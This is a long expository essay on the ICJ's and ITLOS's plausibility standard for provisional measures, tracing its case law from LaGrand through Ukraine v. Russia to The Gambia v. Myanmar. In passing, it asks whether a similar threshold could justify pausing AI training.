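# The plausibility standard for provisional measures at the ICJ and ITLOS

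## How international courts give orders before deciding a case

Provisional measures are binding orders by which an international court protects the rights of the parties to a dispute until it decides the case. They are roughly equivalent to interim injunctions in national law. The state that brings the case (the applicant) asks the court to order the state it accuses (the respondent) to do something or stop doing something. The court rules on this request before the merits stage, when it decides whether anyone broke the law, so it needs a threshold lower than proof. At the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), part of that threshold is plausibility, which means that the rights the applicant wants protected must be at least arguable. How much a court may order on such a limited showing is a long-running question in international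 law. A newer version of the question is whether a similar threshold could justify an immediate pause in training an advanced AI system while experts still dispute the danger.

### Two courts that depend on consent

The ICJ, in The Hague, is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its fifteen judges for nine-year terms. It settles legal disputes between states and gives advisory opinions to UN bodies that ask for them. For disputes, Article 34 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* provides that "only states may be parties in cases before the Court," so companies and individuals can neither sue nor be sued there. If a company causes harm, an applicant has to identify a state that breached a duty of its own.

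The respondent must also have agreed to the Court's jurisdiction. All 193 UN members are parties to the Statute, but that alone does not allow other states to sue them. As the law-of-the-sea scholar Bernard Oxman points out, no international court has jurisdiction over a dispute between states without their consent. Under Article 36 of the Statute, states can consent in several ways. Two states may refer a dispute to the Court together. A treaty may contain a compromissory clause, an article that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court. A state that ratifies such a treaty agrees in advance that other parties may sue it over that treaty only. Or a state may file an optional clause declaration, a standing acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has accepted the same obligation. According to a 2025 United Nations count, 74 of the 193 members had made such a declaration,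 and these declarations often contain exceptions.

ITLOS, in Hamburg, is younger than the ICJ and hears a narrower range of cases. It has 21 judges and began work in October 1996, according to the *Gilberto Amado Memorial Lecture* on its website. It mainly hears disputes about the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the treaty that sets out states' rights and duties at sea. The convention has 170 parties, including states and other entities, according to ITLOS's *Jurisdiction*. Companies can appear before one of the tribunal's chambers in disputes over deep-seabed mining, but otherwise the litigants are almost always states.

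A state that joins UNCLOS consents to compulsory settlement of disputes about the convention, with exceptions for such matters as military activities and sea boundaries. It may choose the forum: ITLOS, the ICJ or one of two kinds of arbitration. If the two sides have not chosen the same forum, the dispute goes by default to an Annex VII tribunal, an arbitration panel formed for that one case. The parties have to appoint its members first, and a lot of damage can occur in the meantime.

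### What Articles 41 and 290 allow

The ICJ's power to order provisional measures comes from one sentence in Article 41 of its Statute, which allows the Court to "indicate" them "if it considers that circumstances so require". The measures must be ones that "ought to be taken to preserve the respective rights of either party". The article does not specify which circumstances require an order.

Article 290(1) of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) allows a court or tribunal that considers that it has jurisdiction prima facie (on a first look) to prescribe "any provisional measures which it considers appropriate under the circumstances". The measures may be used to preserve the parties' "respective rights", as at the ICJ, or "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment". The ICJ Statute does not include the second purpose, so an applicant there has to show a threat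 to a right that a party claims, whereas ITLOS can also protect fish stocks or seawater for their own sake until the final decision.

Article 290(5) covers the period before an Annex VII tribunal is formed. If the parties cannot agree within two weeks on another court to hear the request, ITLOS may order measures if the future tribunal would prima facie have jurisdiction and "the urgency of the situation so requires". The Annex VII tribunal will decide the case itself and, once formed, can change, revoke or confirm the measures ITLOS ordered.

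The two texts also differ in how clearly they make provisional measures binding, a difference that became important later. UNCLOS obliges the parties to "comply promptly" with measures under Article 290. Article 41 of the ICJ Statute has no such wording, and its second paragraph refers to "the measures suggested".

### The five conditions

Since Article 41 leaves the circumstances open, the ICJ has filled the gap through its own case law. Its recent orders go through five conditions, normally in this sequence:

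1. Prima facie jurisdiction: the treaty clause or declaration that the applicant relies on must appear, on a first look, to give the Court power to hear the case.
2. Plausible rights: the rights that the applicant wants protected must be at least arguable, though judges disagree on whether this covers the facts too.
3. Link: the measures requested must serve to protect those rights and not some other interest of the applicant.
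4. Irreparable prejudice: without an order, the rights must be at risk of harm that a later judgment or payment could not undo.
5. Urgency: that risk must be real and imminent, which means that the harm could occur before the Court gives its final decision.

The conditions are cumulative. An applicant that fails one of them gets no measures, however well it does on the other four.

These requirements emerged at very different times. Quazi Omar Foysal, in Verfassungsblog's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (2025), traces prima facie jurisdiction to the 1972 orders against Iceland, irreparable prejudice and urgency to a 1991 dispute between Finland and Denmark, the link requirement to 2007, and plausibility to *Belgium v. Senegal* in 2009. But Beamguard, in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, finds a two-part test of jurisdiction and irreparable harm as early as 1951, in the *Anglo-Iranian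 Oil Company* case. On either account, the Court spelled out the link and plausibility requirements only in the twenty-first century.

The ICJ does not always examine all five conditions for provisional measures. In three recent refusals (*Nicaragua v. Germany*, *Mexico v. Ecuador* and *Equatorial Guinea v. France*), it went straight to the condition or conditions that the request failed. Foysal objects that this makes the Court's orders harder to predict, and several of its judges have also complained. The shortcut is at least logical for a refusal, since the Court can grant measures only if all five conditions are met.

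### LaGrand: the orders bind

For most of the ICJ's history, it was unclear whether states had to obey its provisional measures orders. The Court had avoided the question, and states often ignored the orders; *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) gives examples from 1951, 1972, 1979 and 1993. The Court settled the question in a case about two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom Arizona had sentenced to death. The American authorities had not told them promptly after their arrest that they could contact the German consulate. Germany sued, and on 3 March 1999, with Walter LaGrand's execution imminent, the ICJ ordered the United States to "take all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution until the case was over.

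The State Department forwarded the order to the Governor of Arizona without comment. The US Solicitor General wrote to the Supreme Court that an order of this kind "is not binding", and the Supreme Court refused a stay. Arizona's clemency board had recommended a stay, but the Governor decided against it, and the state executed Walter LaGrand the same day.

In its judgment of 27 June 2001, the ICJ (2001) held that provisional measures orders under Article 41 of its Statute are binding. It reasoned mainly from the Statute's purpose, which is to let the Court settle disputes by binding decisions. The power to order provisional measures exists to prevent either party from destroying the rights at stake before the Court decides, and orders that the parties were free to ignore would not achieve that.

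The drafting history seemed to count against this reading. In 1920 the Brazilian jurist Raul Fernandes had proposed that the Court's predecessor should be able to "order" measures, but the drafters preferred the weaker "indicate" because the Court would have no means of enforcing them. The judges replied that a court can have the authority to give an order even if it cannot enforce it. They then found the United States in breach, applying a fairly modest standard. The order had not required the United States to guarantee a result, or the federal government to use powers it did not have. But the authorities could have done more in the time they had, such as asking for a temporary stay when they passed the order on.

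Once the Court's orders were binding, every request became more serious for the respondent. When an order was in effect advice, granting one on a weak claim did little harm. A binding order restricts a state's freedom to act, perhaps for years, in favour of an applicant that may turn out to be wrong. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) traces how judges responded to this change. In the 2006 *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, Judge Abraham argued that the Court now had to respect the respondent's sovereign rights, and so had to consider the merits to some extent even at this early stage. Two years later, in *Georgia v. Russia*, seven dissenting judges wrote that binding force obliged the Court to be "all the more vigilant" about the conditions for issuing an order. The Court expressly required plausibility in 2009. On this account, the requirement is meant to protect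 respondents from baseless claims.

Because provisional measures are binding, a state can be responsible for disobeying an order even if it is never shown to have violated the right the order protected. In 2017 the ICJ ordered Russia not to keep or impose restrictions on the Crimean Tatars' ability to preserve their representative body, the Mejlis. Russia kept its ban on the Mejlis in place. In its 2024 judgment on the merits, the Court held that Ukraine had not proved the ban to be racial discrimination, but that Russia had still broken the law by disobeying the order.

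There is only weak evidence for the claim, often made by lawyers, that *LaGrand* set off a surge in requests for provisional measures. Saengkrai and Yüksel count the cases with at least one request: 2 out of 40 by 1970, 13 out of 62 by 1990, 41 out of 123 by 2010 and 60 out of 164 by March 2024. The cumulative share rose from 5 to 37 per cent, but about half of the new cases in each period included a request (11 of 22 in the first, 28 of 61 in the second and 19 of 41 in the third), and the first period ended a decade before *LaGrand*. Saengkrai and Yüksel find only a slightly larger share of cases with requests after the judgment, although states now ask for more separate measures each time.

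The Court's own behaviour seems to have changed more. It grants fewer requests exactly as the applicant framed them and more in part, and it grants markedly fewer where there is no armed conflict or imminent threat to life. Other changes in the Court's caseload could explain some of this before-and-after difference, but it is consistent with what the judges were writing at the time.

### The distance between plausible and proved

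In *Belgium v. Senegal* the Court found the rights Belgium claimed plausible because they rested on "a possible interpretation" of the Convention against Torture. In many later cases it has also looked for some evidence that the respondent was violating the right. The judges still work quickly, from reports and pleadings that neither side has had much time to test, and they do not decide which side is correct.

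An applicant must meet a far higher standard to win on the merits than to obtain provisional measures, most of all in genocide cases. Opinio Juris' *From fact finding to fact proving at the ICJ* (2026) summarises two rules the Court laid down in earlier cases about the wars in the former Yugoslavia. The evidence must be "fully conclusive", and where the applicant asks the judges to infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct, that intent must be the only inference they could reasonably draw.

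Suppose an army burns a minority's villages and kills many of the people. At the provisional stage, an applicant may well establish plausibility by pointing to the group's right to protection from genocide and to credible reports of the killings. On the merits, the claim can fail even when the killings are beyond doubt, because the judges may think the army could reasonably have been fighting an insurgency with great brutality or driving people out, without meaning to destroy the group.

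Applicants have rarely gone on from a plausible claim to a proven one. When Bosnia sued Serbia, the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish genocide, but not for committing it. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the Court found The Gambia's claim plausible in 2020. At the hearings in January 2026, The Gambia's lawyer Philippe Sands told the judges that the remaining question was whether they were "fully convinced" (Courthouse News). On 19 November 2026, the Court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority, its first such finding against a state in its 80-year history (AFP, 2026, *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court*).

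### Sudan v. United Arab Emirates: a claim the Court could not hear

Plausibility is second on the list, and in some cases the court does not reach it. On 5 March 2025 Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates (UAE) under the Genocide Convention. It alleged that the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, were murdering, raping and expelling the Masalit people of West Darfur, and that the UAE was supporting the group. It asked the court to order the UAE to do all it could to prevent genocidal acts against the Masalit and to refrain from complicity in them.

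Sudan's only basis for jurisdiction was the convention's compromissory clause, Article IX, which lets any party to a dispute about the convention bring it to the ICJ. But when the UAE joined the convention in 2005, it entered a reservation to Article IX, a statement that it accepted the treaty except for that article. No state, including Sudan, had objected to the reservation.

Sudan needed only an arguable basis for jurisdiction. It first argued that the UAE's reservation to Article IX was vague. The article covers disputes about the convention's interpretation, application or fulfilment, "including those relating to the responsibility of a State for genocide". The reservation omitted the quoted words, so Sudan argued that the UAE might not have meant to exclude cases about its own responsibility. Sudan also argued that the reservation was invalid because shutting out the Court defeated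 the object of a treaty against genocide.

In *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025), the ICJ rejected both arguments in its order of 5 May. It read the word "including" to mean that state responsibility was already part of the broader phrase, which the UAE had excluded in full. It also found the reservation valid, because it removed one method of settling disputes and did not affect the duty not to commit genocide. The Court had given effect to such reservations before, in cases brought by Yugoslavia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Because it lacked prima facie jurisdiction, the Court did not need to examine the other four conditions, and it made no finding on whether the Masalit's rights were plausible or how urgent the danger to them was.

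The judges refused the measures by fourteen votes to two, but voted only nine to seven to strike the case from the Court's list. A refusal of provisional measures does not normally end a case, since the applicant can still argue jurisdiction in full at a later stage. The majority held that the Court manifestly lacked jurisdiction here and that keeping the case would serve no purpose. Five of the judges who voted to refuse the measures also voted to keep the case on the list.

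The Court can also find prima facie jurisdiction over claims that it later decides it cannot hear. In March 2022 it found prima facie jurisdiction over Ukraine's case about the Russian invasion and ordered measures, but Beamguard recalls that it later held that two of Ukraine's core claims fell outside its jurisdiction. The UAE's reservation was too clear for the Court to make that kind of error in Sudan's case. The Court added that states must obey the Genocide Convention whether or not they have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and that they remain responsible for any breach. The UAE therefore still had a duty to obey the Convention, but the ICJ had no power to enforce it in Sudan's case.

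## What must be plausible: the right, the facts or the breach

If the UAE had not entered its reservation, the Court would next have asked whether the rights Sudan claimed were plausible. The ICJ has applied this condition since 2009, but its judges have never settled what has to be plausible. The applicant may only need to show that international law could give it the right it claims, or it may also need some evidence that the respondent is violating that right, which is much harder to gather in the short time before a hearing.

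### Judge Abraham's proposal

In 2006 Argentina asked the ICJ to make Uruguay suspend its permits for two pulp mills on the river between them. Uruguay's lawyers argued that the Court could not protect rights that rested, at first sight, on clearly inadequate legal grounds. Argentina's lawyers replied that the Court had never required any such check. According to Saengkrai and Yüksel, this was the first case where the two sides argued this point at length. The Court refused the measures because it saw no urgency, so it did not have to decide who was right.

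In his separate opinion, Judge Abraham (2006) agreed with the refusal but thought the Court should have answered the question. Most writers at the time believed that the Court should assume the applicant's rights existed and ask only whether they were in danger. Abraham thought this made no sense, because both parties' rights are always at stake. The respondent has at least the right of any sovereign state to act as it likes within the law, and an order to stop building a mill restricts that freedom. The Court therefore needed some reason to believe that the building was unlawful. This had mattered less when states thought they could ignore the Court's orders, but *LaGrand* had held that the orders were binding.

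Abraham was less definite about how good the reason had to be. In the strict version he described, the applicant would have to show some degree of probability that it held the right and that the respondent was likely to infringe it. In the lenient version, it would be enough that the right was "not patently non-existent" and that the Court could not clearly rule out an infringement. He doubted that the Court needed to adopt the strict version. Both versions covered the respondent's conduct as well as the applicant's right, but the Court left out the conduct when it took up his proposal.

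*Separate opinion of Judge Bennouna* raises a narrower form of the same question. Argentina and Uruguay had argued in full over whether Uruguay needed Argentina's agreement before building, and Judge Bennouna asked whether the Court must sometimes check, at least on a first look, that a disputed right exists.

### Adoption in Belgium v. Senegal

The Court adopted the requirement three years later, in *Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2009). Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, was under house arrest in Senegal, and Belgium wanted Senegal either to try him for torture or to extradite him. Belgium asked the Court for an order that would keep him in Senegal until the case ended. The Court said that it should order provisional measures only if the rights a party asserts "are at least plausible". It stated this requirement in a single sentence, in a passage about the link between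 rights and measures.

Senegal accepted that the Convention against Torture bound it. It objected that the convention gave Belgium at most a right to ask for extradition, which could not override Senegal's own right to hold a trial. The Court did not choose between the two interpretations. It found the right Belgium claimed plausible because Belgium's interpretation was a possible one. In assessing plausibility, the Court did not ask whether Senegal was breaking the convention.

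The new condition did not affect the result. Senegal's representatives promised the judges that Habré would not leave while the case was pending, and the Court refused the measures by thirteen votes to one, according to its press release, *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2009).

### Judge Koroma's objection

The ICJ applied the requirement again in 2011, when Costa Rica and Nicaragua both claimed about three square kilometres of wetland on Isla Portillos, beside the San Juan River. According to the Court's summary, Costa Rica claimed sovereignty over the whole of Isla Portillos and a right to protect the environment there. The Court found Costa Rica's title plausible and ordered measures, but declined to say whether Nicaragua's was too.

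Judge Koroma voted for the order but complained that the plausibility criterion seemed to have "appeared out of nowhere" (*Separate Opinion of Judge Koroma*). In 2009 the Court had given no precedent or reason for it and had not acknowledged that it was new. He also disliked the word, because in English a plausible argument can be one that sounds right but is false, and he feared that the standard would let in claims that looked good only at a glance. He had been told that the French word, which was authoritative in 2009, had no such overtone.

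Koroma's more lasting complaint was that it was unclear whether the standard applied to law, to facts or to both. In *Belgium v. Senegal* the Court had looked only at the law. In Costa Rica's case, he thought, the law was beyond argument, since every state has a right to sovereignty over its own territory. The judges had actually examined whether this particular wetland was Costa Rican.

He did not object to a filter as such. It could deter states from bringing hopeless cases just to freeze an opponent's plans. The Court might ask for evidence that would establish the right on its own, or for a reasonable interpretation of the law or the facts, as long as it explained its choice. In the same case, Judge Sepúlveda-Amor also saw an "urgent need" for a more precise standard, because "plausible" is not a legal term of art. The Court still uses the word without defining it.

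### Three readings and an invented dispute

Three readings fit the Court's orders and the judges' opinions. Each one adds a requirement to the one before.

- The legal reading: the right may exist in law. The treaty or customary rule can bear an interpretation that gives a state in the applicant's position the right it claims.
- The factual reading: the applicant may hold the right on these facts. There is also some evidence of the facts on which the right depends, for example that the land belongs to the applicant or that the building is its embassy.
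- The breach reading: the respondent may have violated the right, or may be about to. There is also some evidence for each element of the violation, including intention or knowledge if the rule requires it.

Suppose two states, Upland and Lowland, share a river. Under a treaty between them, a state that draws drinking water from the river has a right against its neighbour polluting it. Lowland finds a pesticide in the water and asks a court to order Upland to stop spraying the fields along its bank. Upland replies that the treaty covers only factory waste. Lowland submits pumping records from a riverside town and laboratory tests of the town's water. Farmers in both countries use the pesticide, and nobody has yet traced the source of the pesticide in the river.

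Lowland succeeds on the legal reading because "pollute" can easily include farm chemicals. It also succeeds on the factual reading, but only because the pumping records show that it drinks the water, and the treaty protects only a state that does. It fails on the breach reading because it has no evidence that the pesticide comes from Upland. The danger to the town is the same on all three readings. Tracing the chemical might take a year, and the town would have to drink the water in the meantime.

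### Ukraine v. Russia in 2017: one claim fails and one passes

In January 2017 Ukraine sued Russia under two treaties and asked for provisional measures under both. One of them, the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, requires states to cooperate to prevent people from financing terrorist acts. Ukraine argued that Russia was breaching this duty by supplying armed groups in eastern Ukraine. It pointed to the shelling of Mariupol, the bombing of a peaceful march in Kharkiv and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. It also cited international monitors' reports of convoys of tanks and heavy artillery crossing the border from Russia.

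In *Application of the ICSFT and CERD* (2017), the ICJ did not doubt that the ICSFT, the convention on terrorism financing, gave Ukraine a right to cooperation. But the right applies only to the offences the convention defines. Whoever provides the funds must intend them to be used for terrorist acts or know that they will be. For attacks of the kind Ukraine mainly relied on, the purpose must also be to intimidate a population or to force a government or international organisation to act. Russia argued that civilians had died in indiscriminate shelling by both sides, which was a matter for the laws of war. The judges accepted that the attacks had killed and injured many civilians, but found too little evidence of intention, knowledge or purpose to make even a plausible case, so they ordered no measures under the ICSFT.

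This is a demanding form of the breach reading. The Court had already found Ukraine's allegations sufficient for prima facie jurisdiction under the same convention, but it did not find them sufficient for plausibility.

In his separate opinion, Judge ad hoc Pocar thought Ukraine had shown enough. (A judge ad hoc is appointed by a party for a single case.) A war crimes tribunal had inferred from the way an attack was carried out that its primary purpose was to spread terror. If judges could draw that inference in a criminal trial, he reasoned, a similar inference was at least plausible here. He would have ordered Russia to cooperate, including by controlling its borders. The majority did not explain what further evidence would have been enough.

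Ukraine also claimed that Russia was discriminating against Crimean Tatars and ethnic Ukrainians in Crimea, in breach of the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination. Its complaints included the ban on the Mejlis and restrictions on teaching in Ukrainian. Russia answered that Ukraine had merely listed alleged wrongs to people of Tatar or Ukrainian origin, without showing that Russia treated them differently from anyone else in Crimea. Massimo Lando (2018), in *Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice*, quotes the Court's test, which required it to be plausible that the acts "constitute acts of racial discrimination". On the evidence, the Court found that some of the acts met this test.

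So the Court used the breach reading for both claims and reached opposite results, probably because the two treaties differ in what a state must prove. The discrimination convention covers measures with a discriminatory purpose or effect, and a state can often document effects from outside. Evidence of what a foreign government intended or knew is usually in that government's own files. If the breach reading is correct, interim protection will be hardest to get for the wrongs that depend most on a state of mind, including genocide, which requires proof of genocidal intent.

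### Ukraine v. Russia in 2022: a right the treaty did not cover

Ukraine sued again days after the full-scale invasion of February 2022, this time under the Genocide Convention. Russia had accused it of committing genocide in the east of the country, and Ukraine asked the Court to declare that it had not. Iglesias Vázquez (2025), in *A vueltas con las medidas provisionales en la Corte Internacional de Justicia*, calls this "reverse compliance", because the applicant wants a ruling that it has obeyed the treaty, and notes that no state had brought such a claim to the Court before.

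According to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Plausibility test in the Recent Provisional Measures Orders*, Ukraine claimed two rights: not to face a false claim of genocide, and not to suffer military operations based on an abuse of the convention. Völkerrechtsblog's *reinventing an unfortunate invention* also notes that the judges had seen no evidence to support Russia's accusation of genocide. They stressed that states must carry out the convention in good faith. In March 2022 they found it plausible that Ukraine had a right not to be attacked on this ground, and ordered Russia to "immediately suspend the military operations".

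Nobody doubted that Russia had invaded. The difficult legal question was whether the Genocide Convention, which obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, also gives them a right not to be invaded on a false charge of it. On 2 February 2024 the Court held that it does not. Even if Russia had accused Ukraine in bad faith and used the accusation as a pretext, that would not in itself violate the Convention, and the legality of the invasion depended on other rules that the Court had no jurisdiction to apply. The Court allowed only Ukraine's request for a ruling that it had not committed genocide to proceed.

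A plausible claim can fail later, so the 2024 judgment does not show that the judges misapplied their test in 2022. But the 2022 decision is hard to reconcile with the one in 2017. In 2017 the Court would not order Russia to help stop terrorist financing, because the evidence of intent was weak. In 2022 it ordered Russia to halt a war, based on a right that turned out not to be in the treaty. The Court described its test as plausibility both times, although it was strict about the facts in 2017 and generous about the law in 2022.

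### Has the standard risen?

Lando argues that the Court's test for plausibility has changed. He distinguishes legal plausibility, which concerns the applicant's right, from factual plausibility, which concerns the respondent's conduct. He says that from 2009 to 2014 the Court asked only whether the right might exist. In *Timor-Leste v. Australia*, for example, Australian officials had seized documents from Timor-Leste's lawyer. The Court found it sufficient that a right to confidential legal advice might follow from the equality of states.

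Lando dates the change to a 2016 case about a building on the avenue Foch in Paris. French authorities had searched and seized it, and Equatorial Guinea claimed that it was an embassy. This time the judges looked at the facts, noting that Equatorial Guinea claimed to have used the building as its mission since October 2011 and that France accepted that some embassy services had moved there from the summer of 2012. The two orders of 2017 followed, in Ukraine's case and in India's case about Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom Pakistan had sentenced to death without allowing India consular access.

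The starting date is open to doubt. Lando counts the Isla Portillos order of 2011 as purely legal because its evidence concerned whether Costa Rica held the territory. But the evidence about the avenue Foch building served the same kind of purpose, since the building had special protection only if it was an embassy. Both orders fit the factual reading, and the first clear move from facts to breach came only in 2017. That move was less new than it looked, because Abraham's proposal had included the respondent's conduct from the start.

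The standard has not risen steadily in later cases. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026) find that the Court has alternated between requiring a legal basis and, more strictly, requiring evidence of a violation, and that it has taken the stricter approach in most recent cases. The following table sorts eight orders by the reading that seems to fit each best.

| Case | What the Court examined | Closest reading |
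|---|---|---|
| *Belgium v. Senegal* (2009) | A possible interpretation of the Convention against Torture | Legal |
| *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2011) | Evidence and arguments about title to a wetland | Factual |
| *Timor-Leste v. Australia* (2014) | Whether confidentiality might follow from the equality of states | Legal |
| *Equatorial Guinea v. France* (2016) | The use of a building as an embassy | Factual |
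| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2017) | Evidence of terrorist financing and of discrimination | Breach |
| *Qatar v. UAE* (2018) | Evidence that the UAE's measures targeted only Qataris | Breach |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2022) | A new right under the Genocide Convention, and the lack of evidence for Russia's accusation | Legal, with some facts |
| *Canada and the Netherlands v. Syria* (2023) | Syria's duties under the Convention against Torture | Legal |

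The Syrian case is the clearest step back from requiring evidence to show plausibility. Syria did not attend the hearing, but it sent a letter arguing that the applicants had to present specific evidence of torture before their rights could be plausible. The Court found the rights plausible based on the convention itself. According to EJIL: Talk!, it considered evidence of torture, from reports by a UN commission of inquiry, under the separate conditions of irreparable harm and urgency.

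Saengkrai and Yüksel explain the swings partly by what the parties choose to argue. France disputed the status of the building, so the Court had to address it. Lando had already rejected a similar explanation, because the judges did not consider breach in 2011, when Nicaragua disputed facts, but did in 2017, when Pakistan disputed none of India's facts. He concluded that the reason for the change was unclear, and nobody seems to have found a better answer since. Iglesias Vázquez also finds that the Court applies the test unevenly. She adds that the test is hard to separate from prima facie jurisdiction, because for both, the judges ask whether the acts complained of come under the treaty.

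### Arguments for a strict test and a lenient one

Lando's main argument for looking at conduct is that almost every applicant under a treaty would pass a purely legal test, because a right expressly granted by a treaty in force certainly exists. A respondent could then be placed under a binding order without any evidence that it had done wrong. This argument is persuasive for a case like Jadhav's, where the treaty plainly provides for consular access. It is too sweeping as a general rule, as Ukraine's genocide case later showed. States often disagree about what rights a treaty contains, and a closer look at the law in 2022 might have changed the result in that case.

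Supporters of a lenient test see plausibility as a way to screen out weak claims and leave the rest for the merits. Responding to the suggestion that the Court should demand more when the accusation is exceptionally grave, Claus Kress, a judge ad hoc in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, wondered whether gravity did not "point in the opposite direction", since provisional measures are meant to protect and the values at stake are fundamental. An applicant also has little time, and the respondent may control the evidence. The four other conditions still help prevent unnecessary orders.

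Another concern, which Judge Owada raised in Ukraine's 2017 case, is that a close look at the evidence will commit the judges too early. Lando replies that the Court is used to changing its mind between stages. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil* it ordered measures in 1951 and decided a year later that it had no jurisdiction. He also has not found that the stricter test slows the Court down. The Court took just over three months to rule on Ukraine's request in 2017, a week less than in *Belgium v. Senegal*. Lando concedes that states may be tempted to overload the judges with evidence that belongs at the merits stage.

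Defenders of a strict test can point to how much an applicant now gains from an order. Saengkrai and Yüksel observe that if the Court has jurisdiction, a state that expects its opponent to disobey an order needs to show only a plausible right and an imminent danger to obtain a finding of responsibility, as happened with the ban on the Mejlis. They advise applicants to present some evidence anyway, since nobody can predict which approach the judges will take.

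Neither side says much about the respondent's rights, although they were the reason for Abraham's proposal. The Court tests only the applicant's claim. Judge Greenwood objected to this in *Timor-Leste v. Australia*, where he thought Australia's right to protect the safety of its officials was also plausible. Judge Pocar thought that checking the applicant's rights already takes the respondent's into account. That check seems insufficient, because orders that pass it can burden respondents very differently. The Court ordered Syria to prevent torture, which Syria already had to do, whereas an order against Uruguay would have stopped it from building mills that might have been lawful. By Abraham's reasoning, an order that may restrict lawful conduct needs stronger grounds, but the Court has never openly adjusted the standard in this way.

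### Human vulnerability as an alternative

In his separate opinion in Ukraine's 2017 case, Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade argued that where people are in danger, their vulnerability is a more compelling test than the plausibility of a state's rights. He repeated the argument in two cases the following year. Treaties against torture or racial discrimination exist to protect people, and in his view it is strange to make that protection depend on how well a government has pleaded its case.

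His approach could have changed the result on terrorist financing. Russia itself said that shelling was killing civilians in eastern Ukraine, so their vulnerability was not in dispute, whatever Russian officials intended or knew. But vulnerability does not establish who owes the civilians protection. They could have been in mortal danger without any breach of the financing convention, and the ICJ can only protect rights that it might later uphold in the case before it. Vulnerability also overlaps heavily with irreparable harm, which the Court examines anyway.

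A more modest version, which avoids some of these problems, would have the Court keep plausibility but accept less evidence where lives are at risk. This is close to what Kress suggested. EJIL: Talk! quotes his view that the Court had applied a low standard to genocidal intent in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. But the Court has not adopted vulnerability as a test of its own.

### No agreed probability

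Judge Owada's separate opinion of 2017, which Lando discusses, comes closest to putting a number on plausibility. Owada considered the dispute over Isla Portillos, in which the Court had found Costa Rica's title plausible and left open whether Nicaragua's was too. Two states cannot both be more likely than not to own the whole of the same wetland, so if plausible meant a chance above 50 per cent, the finding for Costa Rica would have ruled out the plausibility of Nicaragua's title. Owada inferred that the required certainty could be below 50 per cent.

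The argument sets an upper limit on the standard but no lower limit, so it is compatible with a threshold of 45 per cent or of 5 per cent. Lando points out that it also seems to apply only where both sides claim the same right, which they did not do in either of Ukraine's cases.

The other formulations of the standard don't give a percentage. Judge Greenwood asked for a "reasonable possibility" that the right exists in law and applies to the applicant's case, and Judge Koroma wrote of a "reasonable chance" of winning. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* and the Syrian case, the Court relied on UN investigators who had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the events had happened. EJIL: Talk! takes this to mean that such findings are enough for plausibility.

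A percentage threshold for plausibility would settle little until the Court also chose between the three readings. Suppose an applicant has a 40 per cent chance of being right about the law and, independently, a 40 per cent chance of proving the breach. The whole claim then has only a 16 per cent chance of succeeding. The Court has never said whether it would consider such a claim plausible.

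## The Gambia v. Myanmar: from a plausible claim to a proven one

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* the ICJ considered the same allegations twice. In January 2020 it found unanimously that they supported a plausible claim, and in November 2026 it found by nine votes to six that The Gambia had proved them. Most of the judges who sat at both stages voted against the finding of genocide.

The allegations concern what Myanmar called "clearance operations" in Rakhine State, near Bangladesh. According to The Gambia, soldiers began attacking the Rohingya there in October 2016 and resumed on a larger scale in August 2017, killing and raping people and burning villages, often with the inhabitants locked inside their houses. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Myanmar said it was fighting an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army.

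The Gambia was the first state to sue under the Genocide Convention without having suffered any injury of its own, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. Myanmar objected that Bangladesh was the specially affected state and could not sue because of its own declaration about Article IX. The Court answered that all parties to the convention share an interest in preventing genocide, so any of them may call another to account. Myanmar, unlike the UAE, had accepted Article IX without a reservation, and the Court found prima facie jurisdiction.

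### The evidence in January 2020

The ICJ relied mainly on the reports of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, a group of investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. In 2018 the Mission had found "reasonable grounds" to conclude that serious crimes against the Rohingya, including genocide, warranted criminal investigation and prosecution. It listed the stripping of rights, dehumanising rhetoric, planning, mass killing and destruction of homes, and concluded that the factors allowing an inference of genocidal intent were present. In August 2019, after further investigation, it reached the same conclusions.

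The Court also cited a General Assembly resolution of December 2018, which was worded more cautiously on genocide than on other crimes. The resolution referred to the Mission's findings that crimes against humanity and war crimes "have been committed", but on genocide only to its finding that there was enough information for an investigation and prosecution, so that a competent court could decide.

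Myanmar itself supplied some of the evidence at the hearings in December 2019, when its representatives accepted that soldiers might have used disproportionate force in some cases or failed to distinguish clearly enough between fighters and civilians. This concession concerned conduct, not intent, and was consistent with Myanmar's account of a counter-insurgency campaign that had sometimes gone too far.

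### Myanmar's argument and the Court's answer

Myanmar argued that the Court should ask whether the claim was plausible on the facts, though it did not directly dispute that the rights were plausible. It said a plausible claim of genocide had to include evidence of genocidal intent, because intent distinguishes genocide from other crimes. Since the accusation was exceptionally grave, Myanmar added, the Court should check whether it was plausible that genocidal intent was the only inference the evidence allowed. Myanmar argued that the request should fail if the evidence also pointed to another explanation.

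The Gambia replied that this would require a decision on the merits. It also argued that the same acts can amount to several crimes, so evidence of another crime does not rule out genocidal intent.

Part of Myanmar's argument is reasonable. A claim's chance of success depends on what the applicant will eventually have to prove, so a court could ask whether the evidence might one day exclude every other explanation. But under Myanmar's test, any evidence for another explanation would defeat the request. Some such evidence nearly always exists before a trial, even if it is only the respondent's own account of what its army was doing.

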